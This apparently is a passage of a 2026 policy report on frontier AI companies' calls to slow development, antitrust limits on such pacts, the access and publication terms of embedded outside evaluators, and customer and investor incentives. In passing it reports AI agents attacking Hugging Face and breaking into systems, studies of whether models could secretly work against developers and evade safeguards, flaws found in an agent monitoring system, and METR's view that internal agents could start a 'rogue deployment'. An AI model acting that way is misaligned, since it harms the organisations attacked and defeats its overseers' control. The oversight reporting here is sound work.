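It is unclear whether the two companies have repeated the exercise. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* describes joint evaluations involving OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but sharing a testing method demands less of a company than letting a competitor publish its faults.

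### The calls to slow down together

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), they said that competitive pressure was too strong for any company to slow down alone. They asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building new ones.

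Amodei took up the idea on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that more capable agents than those that attacked Hugging Face could do far more damage. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

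1. Each frontier company accepts embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The second step requires the most from competitors. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, gives an example. If a model could break into computer systems at a certain rate, its developer would have to pass agreed alignment checks before going further. Companies could also limit the computing power they use for training, the kinds of training they do, or the use of AI to improve AI.

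*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, but their executives didn't all mean the same thing. Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier development, and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis also agreed. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), endorsed the call but later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This would still let companies build and use ever more powerful models internally, which is much of what worried Amodei.

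Two other executives put more emphasis on what each company should do on its own. Mark Zuckerberg replied that companies already have a strong incentive to fix their models because consumers will never buy a dangerous product, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. His argument that safety is profitable has the gap noted earlier, since buyers may not care about harm to other people. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that companies must pause unsafe products until they know how to control them. A company can do that without making an agreement or buying fewer chips.

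### What followed

By mid-September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relayed a Bloomberg report that the talks seemed to concern safety work rather than a broader agreement to slow down. The White House Accord of 29 September is about companies policing themselves and sets no common limit on development speed.

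Governments were not eager for a slowdown either. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times newspaper called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China get ahead and wants tighter restrictions on selling it advanced chips. This position may reassure Americans, but it makes his third step harder.

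*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an analysis of the prospectus Anthropic gave investors in October, reports that the company will host embedded evaluators on its own but thinks the rest of the plan has to apply across the industry. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic also treats AI that improves AI as the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. Amodei wants the industry to slow this process down, so Anthropic would give up something it considers vital if it slowed down alone.

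Anthropic nevertheless took two further steps alone on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading. It postponed training its next model from November to January and introduced an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column, reports that Amodei suggested Congress require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long.

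Altman and Brockman published their own proposal the same day. They want limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, with stronger safeguards before each new threshold. They also want common standards, so that companies that take longer to test their systems don't lose out to faster ones. OpenAI said its pause in September had hurt it competitively. Hassabis endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

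Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, no new law had passed, and the companies had not announced a joint limit on the pace of development.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Any AI company may slow down by itself, but an agreement between rivals to slow down together raises a legal problem.

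Suppose two companies are each thinking of spending $3 billion on a better model. If only one builds it, that company takes $5 billion of sales from the other. If both build it, each keeps its customers and is $3 billion poorer, but the customers get a better model for the same price. Each company will build, because building leaves it better off whatever its rival does. If they could agree to wait, each would save $3 billion, but their customers would still have the old model.

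The companies would profit from this agreement even if the new model were perfectly safe, so a judge can't infer from the agreement that they fear the model. Antitrust law protects competition largely for the sake of buyers, who would lose under this agreement.

Courts have two main ways to judge an agreement between competitors. If its only purpose is to limit competition, for example by fixing prices or cutting output, it is illegal *per se*, and the court won't consider whether it had benefits. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat a pact to slow AI development as a limit on output. If the court saw the pact as a "naked" restriction, not part of a legitimate joint project, it probably wouldn't accept safety as a defense.

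The Supreme Court faced a similar argument in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, claiming that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself was bad for safety. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this case may prevent courts from accepting other kinds of benefits as an excuse for harm to competition.

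Other lawyers are less pessimistic. Clubic reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition. He considers them lawful under the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which allows restrictions on competition that a legitimate joint project needs. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have hurt their own case by talking about slowing down, when they could have stressed joint work on safety protocols and presented later releases as a side effect.

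Combining Holland & Knight's analysis with Mondaq's gives a rough ranking of legal risk:

| Form of cooperation | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about jailbreaks, attacks and incidents | Low | They resemble the exchanges about cyber threats that officials accepted in 2014 |
| Joint safety research and testing | Fairly low | Each company still decides what to build and when to release it |
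| Common safety standards | Depends on the details | They may shape products or keep competitors out |
| Agreed limits on computing power, training or release dates | High | They look like a limit on output |

Competition law is most permissive toward cooperation that leaves each company free to set its own pace, but in the race models, pace is the decision companies get wrong. Each company can accept embedded evaluators without an agreement, which gives its rivals a reason to trust it. This partly solves the problem if the companies are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to cooperate if the others do, rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

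### Exemptions and guidance

Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The companies later asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Altman thought companies could start work without a waiver or exemption. Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) quotes him as welcoming a federal framework with consistent safety requirements but seeing no need to wait for it. Both men may be right, because discussing safeguards is legally much safer than agreeing on the pace of development.

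The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives companies some protection from antitrust liability. It requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in advance face lower damages if they lose. But the Act is a poor fit for an agreement to do less research, and the law firm Holland & Knight considers its protection only partial.

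Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. This would help the Frontier Model Forum more than Amodei's second step. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), supporters reportedly attached it to the annual defense bill, which Congress was still negotiating at the start of December.

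Companies have little official guidance on collaborating with competitors. The Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines in December 2024, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) noted in July that the Justice Department and the FTC were still working on an update. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, has said that any frontier company with a concern "would get a meeting".

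A company can also describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge it. Most of the experts in the Chamber's November survey preferred this sort of guidance to an exemption. One said industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. The Chamber is a business lobby, but it chose experts from across the political spectrum.

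Guidance from federal officials doesn't stop private lawsuits. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind those products. They claim that the executives' public statements amounted to an illegal deal that makes subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption. To win, they'll have to show a real agreement, and four executives praising the same plan in public may not count as one. But even a weak lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to keep safety talks vague.

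### When safety cooperation becomes a cartel

A cartel could also make AI less safe. Clubic cites European carmakers that cooperated on reducing emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. AI companies could do the same with safety tests by agreeing on a standard they all already pass, so that none of them has to pay for stricter tests. Roger Alford, a law professor and former antitrust official, warned that an agreement not to introduce safety measures could be illegal for this reason.

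Common standards can also give the companies that write them power over their rivals. AI Central points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it. The newsletter also discusses Project Glasswing, a consortium in which Anthropic lets selected partners use a Mythos model to find security holes in important software. Anthropic had a good reason to limit access, but the limit gives its partners an advantage because they get a powerful tool that other businesses can't buy.

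David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and their request for an exemption a pretext for a cartel. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He also notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when it asked everyone to slow down.

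These critics describe a real incentive, as the $3 billion example shows, but they haven't shown that a cartel exists. The companies made their proposals in public and asked for government involvement, while cartels usually prefer secrecy. An agreement would be hard to use as a cartel if its limits applied only to dangerous capabilities, ended when a model passed independent tests and left prices alone, but a general promise to release models less often would be much easier to abuse.

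### Does cooperation shrink as it gets more expensive?

So far, frontier AI companies have cooperated mainly in ways that cost them little. They have shared warnings through the Frontier Model Forum since 2025 and have tested each other's released models at least once, but they have not agreed to limit how fast they develop new ones. Cost may not be the whole explanation, because the more expensive forms of cooperation are also legally riskier and harder to verify.

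Mutual testing could help to separate these causes. It carries fairly little legal risk, and the 2025 exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic did no obvious harm to either company. If they have stopped testing each other's models, antitrust law is a poor excuse. A regular exchange that included unreleased models would be a much better sign of commitment, because each company would risk giving a competitor both commercial secrets and a reason to call for a delay.

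An agreed slowdown could cost each company less than slowing down alone, or even save it money. But Musk expects research to continue, Zuckerberg doesn't think the industry needs to slow down, and Chinese developers have made no promise to join. Anthropic's 14-day wait may be about the longest it thinks it can accept under those conditions.

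## Whether outside evaluators can check companies that choose them

An agreement between AI companies to slow down would be worth little if nobody could check that they had slowed down, and the same goes for a company's claim that its model is safe. But companies can't publish all the evidence, since some of it would help thieves or competitors.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent experts examine this kind of material in confidence and publish their conclusions, much as financial auditors do with a company's books. They argue that publishing the material wouldn't be enough on its own, because many of the details take expert judgement to interpret. In the unravelling model, an auditor makes it harder for a company to lie and lowers c, the cost of disclosure, because the details stay private.

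When a company chooses its own outside auditor, the public has to trust the auditor instead of the company. That is an improvement only if the auditor can see enough, can publish what it finds, and doesn't need to keep the company happy.

Evaluators also need to keep secrets, because a company that knows the questions in a safety test can train its model to pass. *Position* (2025) argues that outside evaluation works only if both sides can keep some things private, and that current methods protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly. Embedding evaluators in a company may make this worse, since they will find it hard to keep a test secret while working in the company's office on its laptop.

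### Who decides what evaluators may publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October, both companies were privately asking for strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently softened its position with some evaluators.

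Neither company fully denied the story. Anthropic told Reuters that the story did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

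The companies' main worry was that evaluators might take secrets to their rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The worry has some basis, since METR, the best known of the evaluators, disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

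The dispute is hard to settle because trade secrets and evidence of danger are often the same information. An evaluator needs to know why a company's models are improving quickly to judge how soon they will be dangerous, but that information is also valuable to competitors.

In September, more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions for evaluators, such as independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR published its own proposal on 14 October. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to publicly disclose any redactions or limits on access. Private interviews are hard to hold when an employee watches the evaluators work, so the two sides still disagreed on this point.

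### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

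METR doesn't need Anthropic's permission to publish its findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR may publicly disagree with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

This right to object is valuable because it helps readers interpret a company's silence. In the unravelling model, silence is weak evidence of bad news when a company may have nothing to report. But if METR says that Anthropic removed a finding it should have kept, readers know that something was withheld and have reason to be suspicious.

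Only METR has these terms. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluator:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, so Anthropic can still block publication on one of the most serious risks. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and was in talks with others, including Hugging Face.

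Legal privilege probably deserves the most attention of the off-limits categories. Companies often put lawyers in charge of investigating an accident, which can make parts of the investigation privileged. If Anthropic did this routinely, METR could lose access to information about the incidents it most needs to examine.

Anthropic likens METR to a bank examiner. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice, while six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". A more basic difference is that Anthropic chose METR and can presumably end the arrangement, while a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

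### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations, which it calls embedded assessors:

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them |
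| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and then the monitoring of its models |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | What goes on inside models during training |

OpenAI offers access to unreleased models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and some of its researchers, but each assessor gets only what its assignment requires. METR, for example, can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but the first phase is limited to one training run.

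Apollo has published its terms in the most detail. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, including a list of the questions they couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, even the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

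Another rule covers what employees tell Apollo. If an engineer mentions that a team skipped a safety test, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence least likely to be written down.

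These terms fall short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Even Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, such as an engineer who wants to warn Apollo about her manager, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before a substantive conversation.

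OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It may do so, since it calls these agreements a first phase. But it described the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz noticed that it didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak had been the technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so he knew what such work requires, though he has a dispute with the company.

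As of the end of November, OpenAI had not done what Altman promised, though it had opened more of its work to outsiders than any law required. Its terms for outside evaluators had also improved since the summer, when it let one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research test the system that monitors its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, those two could publish only a broad summary of their 61-page report and couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

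### What the evaluators have published

METR's biggest test so far was a separate investigation at Anthropic, which began before the embedding arrangement. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. They had access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. In informal polls, Anthropic employees guessed that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up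 the whole company to the same degree.

METR also compared its findings with Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR published this two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, which shows that an evaluator chosen by a company can contradict it at an awkward time. Some investors would be pleased to hear that research was going twice as fast, which perhaps made the timing less awkward, but no company wants to be told before a share sale that its risk report understated something.

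Anthropic's redactions removed most of the evidence in the report that METR had found most useful. METR could disclose this and publish its overall conclusions, but it acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. "We redacted a lot," wrote Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

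The second reason is a good one if AI development is already dangerously fast. But outsiders can't assess it, because they can't tell how useful the redacted evidence would be to a competitor without seeing it.

The redactions make it harder for outsiders to check Anthropic's own promises. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had read the report, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Most of the company's remaining duty to delay depends on that threshold. Outsiders can read the policy and METR's estimate, but they can't examine the evidence to decide whether Cotra is right.

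The investigation of the Hugging Face attack had a different problem, which was incomplete data. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps in the data. Evaluators can ask for missing records only if they realise that the records should exist.

Google and Meta have also let METR examine them, joining Anthropic and OpenAI in the pilot that METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and confidential information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (agents running without human knowledge or permission)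 but couldn't have made it hard to shut down. xAI did not take part. Like Google and Meta, it has signed the White House Accord, which calls for independent evaluation but doesn't explain how it should work.

### Depending on a company's goodwill

Companies choose their evaluators, and paying them can give the evaluators another reason to be lenient. METR has largely avoided the problem of payment. It is funded mainly by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it is under little financial pressure to win clients. However, it does use a significant number of free tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for using a model, from the companies it studies.

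Other evaluators are closer to the industry. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings, and Mowshowitz thought it looked a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal is a sign of independence, but the possibility of another offer could still make a company hesitate to embarrass a potential buyer.

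An evaluator funded by donations still depends on the company for access. Suppose it expects to do ten more assessments there, each as useful as the present one. Including a blunt criticism would make the present report 10% more useful but has a 2% chance of ending the relationship. The expected loss is 2% of ten assessments, or 20% of one, which is twice the gain. Even without a threat from the company, an evaluator that cares only about informing the public would leave the criticism out.

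METR has been unusually frank about how its relationships with companies affect its reports. In its pilot with the four companies, each could withdraw before approving the use of its confidential information, and METR would not disclose the withdrawal. METR objected only to fairly serious redactions, avoided comparing the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood changed the emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They said the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had affected their judgement calls. They stood by their conclusions and said that nothing else important to them had been removed.

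Each of these choices is defensible, and evaluators can't find anything without access. But letting companies withdraw without disclosure skews the evidence. If a company had left the pilot after METR found something alarming, the public would have seen a reassuring report about the remaining three and wouldn't have known that a fourth had taken part. METR plans a similar exercise in late 2026, and companies could show good faith by giving up the right to withdraw quietly.

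Brundage and colleagues recommend requiring auditors to disclose their financial ties to the companies, setting standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and making people wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also recommend creating a body that audits the auditors and can take away their accreditation, like the one that oversees US accounting firms. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce co-wrote the paper. They stand to gain if auditing grows, but these rules would also bind them.

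Requiring every frontier company to accept the same review terms might help most, because a company couldn't get an easier review by switching evaluators and an evaluator would have less to lose by being blunt. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could also take some of the choice away from the company's managers by using its power to request outside reviews. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the Trust had not requested one for the August report, although METR reviewed two sections of it.

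### How much assurance the checks give

Readers need a way to tell a brief review from a thorough one. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR corrected people who thought it had audited GPT-4 and Claude. It described that work as informal pilots or research collaborations, done under confidentiality agreements, that provided no meaningful oversight.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which describe how much confidence an audit can give. The last column is a rough placement of the arrangements of 2026:

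| Level | What it involves | Closest current examples |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best practice as of January 2026; auditors still rely heavily on what the company provides | SecureBio at Anthropic; the assessors at OpenAI |
| AAL-2 | More confidential access, less reliance on the company's word, and a view of the whole company | METR at Anthropic, if it covers enough of the company |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Not yet feasible; at the top level, auditors could rule out significant deception | None |

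"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. OpenAI gives its assessors some of the access that AAL-2 would require, but their assignments are too narrow to assess the whole company. METR's position at Anthropic looks more promising, and it will deserve an AAL-2 rating if METR's staff can investigate the company's decisions, such as why managers overruled a warning, as well as its models.

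The levels measure what the auditor can be sure of, but people who read the audit may have reason to be sure of much less. METR had very deep access for its November report, but a reader who doesn't trust METR learned little from it.

No current arrangement could reliably catch a company that deliberately deceives its evaluators, because the company still controls most of the records. Brundage and colleagues think catching such a company will take new technical methods as well as better access. For now, embedded evaluators are better at finding honest mistakes than deliberate deception. They can also make lying harder by talking to many people, who would all have to keep the same secret, but OpenAI's rule about approved staff makes this less effective.

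Krell's objection about numbers is also serious, but its force depends on how evaluators work. Six people reading records at random would probably miss a rare failure, whereas Anthropic's targeted search of its test records found its three breaches within two days. So six evaluators allowed to search all the records could achieve more than sixty evaluators who see only what the company gives them.

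Findings also go out of date. METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July and published their summary on 22 October. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes. OpenAI had also been expanding the system while they tested it. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when the conditions they depend on change. Companies that release new models every few weeks would then need continuous checks, which is the best argument for having evaluators work on site.

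## Whether customers, investors and owners reward caution

An outside evaluator can report a danger, but the company decides whether to hold back a product because of it. That decision depends partly on customers, investors, and the owners who can appoint or remove directors.

In its prospectus of 26 October 2026, Anthropic told investors that its safety positioning may attract some enterprises. It also warned that its precautions could make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, so sales figures are a better guide than warnings.

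### What customers pay for

A business that asks for a "safe" model may want one that makes few mistakes, keeps company data private, or refuses to help people hurt strangers. Buyers have a selfish reason to pay for accuracy and privacy, but not for protecting strangers.

In an information sheet for corporate customers, Anthropic presented its safety research as a way to keep AI "a reliable and beneficial tool for enterprises".

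The pitch has at least not hurt sales. More than 11,900 customers each brought in $100,000 or more in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Existing customers spent roughly $900 for every $100 they had spent the year before. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that the large customers include more than half of the Fortune 500. They kept buying in a year when Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, either because its candour reassured them or because they weren't very interested in the disclosure.

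Anthropic's growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz blames customers' dislike of several Claude models, strong competition from GPT-6 Astra, and the data retention rules for Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The break-ins may also have put some buyers off, since Anthropic disclosed them in July. But his explanations all concern what buyers get from the product.

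The dispute over data retention is the clearest example of buyers wanting one kind of safety at the expense of another. Banks, hospitals and other companies with confidential data often want an AI company to keep no record of what they send it. But Anthropic wants to monitor use, because it can't easily detect sophisticated cyberattacks without looking at patterns over time. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a compromise worked out with more than 100 customers. The company will store the data it needs for monitoring on cloud systems that the customer controls.

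Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with no data retention. They immediately get the privacy they wanted, while the public has to wait for the fuller monitoring. The customers have good reasons to protect confidential records, but they also have some interest in monitoring because, according to Anthropic, attackers sometimes steal their login details.

Safeguards can also turn away customers with harmless purposes. In *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved* (the title is one of Anthropic's goals), Davis quotes the company's admission that its safeguards sometimes block security defenders and researchers. These users can apply for verified access, but the review can take days or weeks.

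Buyers seem to respond quickly to price. On Vercel, a platform for building web applications, open models processed more than half of text traffic in August, up from 13% in April, according to Yeni Şafak. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove many of its safeguards, so the developers who switched were probably not paying for safeguards that protect other people. Anthropic still took nearly two thirds of spending on Vercel, which suggests developers will pay a lot more for a better model when the work needs it.

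None of these figures isolates the demand for caution. To measure it, a researcher would have to offer businesses two models with the same price, accuracy and privacy, only one of which protected outsiders well. Claude's sales can't show how much customers value caution, because Claude differs from its competitors in too many other ways.

### What a delay costs

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). More than 80% of that came from models less than six months old, which therefore brought in at least $4.5 billion a month on average.

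The cost of a delay depends on how many customers would leave because of it, and the 80% figure measures only how quickly customers upgrade to the newest model. If that model came out a month later, many of them would keep paying for the old one, so it would be a mistake to conclude that a month's delay costs $4.5 billion.

As an illustration with invented assumptions, suppose a new range of models would earn $4.5 billion a month. In the first month of a delay, customers take 10% of that spending elsewhere and spend the rest on the company's older models. The share they take elsewhere rises by 10 percentage points each month, up to 100%, as competitors release better models.

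| Length of delay | Lost sales in the last month | Total lost sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $0.45 billion | $0.45 billion |
| 4 months | $1.8 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 12 months | $4.5 billion | $33.75 billion |

A four-month delay is assumed to cost ten times as much as a one-month delay, because older models become harder to sell. This could help explain why companies have accepted pauses of weeks more readily than long ones. It is reasonable to assume that losses grow with each month, since none of the leading companies has stayed ahead for long, and Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models are only about four months behind closed ones. If a company released nothing for four months, its customers might be able to download a model about as good as its best product.

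The real losses could be much smaller for a company with a lead. Anthropic's revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter, even though it held back the Mythos models for most of that time. Revenue might have grown faster with Mythos on sale, but the delay was not ruinous.

Anthropic could probably afford even the twelve-month delay in the illustration. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it sold any shares to the public. It has to pay $69.8 billion within a year on existing commitments, nearly all for computing power. It also made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after spending $5 billion on short-term computing power (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). So a long delay would be more likely to make Anthropic lose its place in the market than go bankrupt.

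### A customer that punished restraint

The US government stopped buying from Anthropic because the company limited how customers could use its models. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk".

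The courts have disagreed about the designation. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), a federal court in California ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful retaliation and that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. In September, a divided panel of appeals judges in Washington upheld the designation in a separate case. By late October, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear that case.

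A government ban can hurt a company beyond the loss of the government's own business. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that other customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Its revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the ban, so the ban evidently didn't deter most buyers. A company that depended more on government contracts might have given in.

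The dispute is better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than most of its pauses. The limits protect people who are not its customers, such as those the government might put under surveillance, and Anthropic could presumably have ended the dispute by dropping the limits. Refusing to do so was an unusually large risk for a company that only wanted good publicity. A sceptic could reply that the refusal impressed recruits and some customers. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei accepts that people can suggest ulterior motives for each of the decisions he says were costly.

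### What investors paid for

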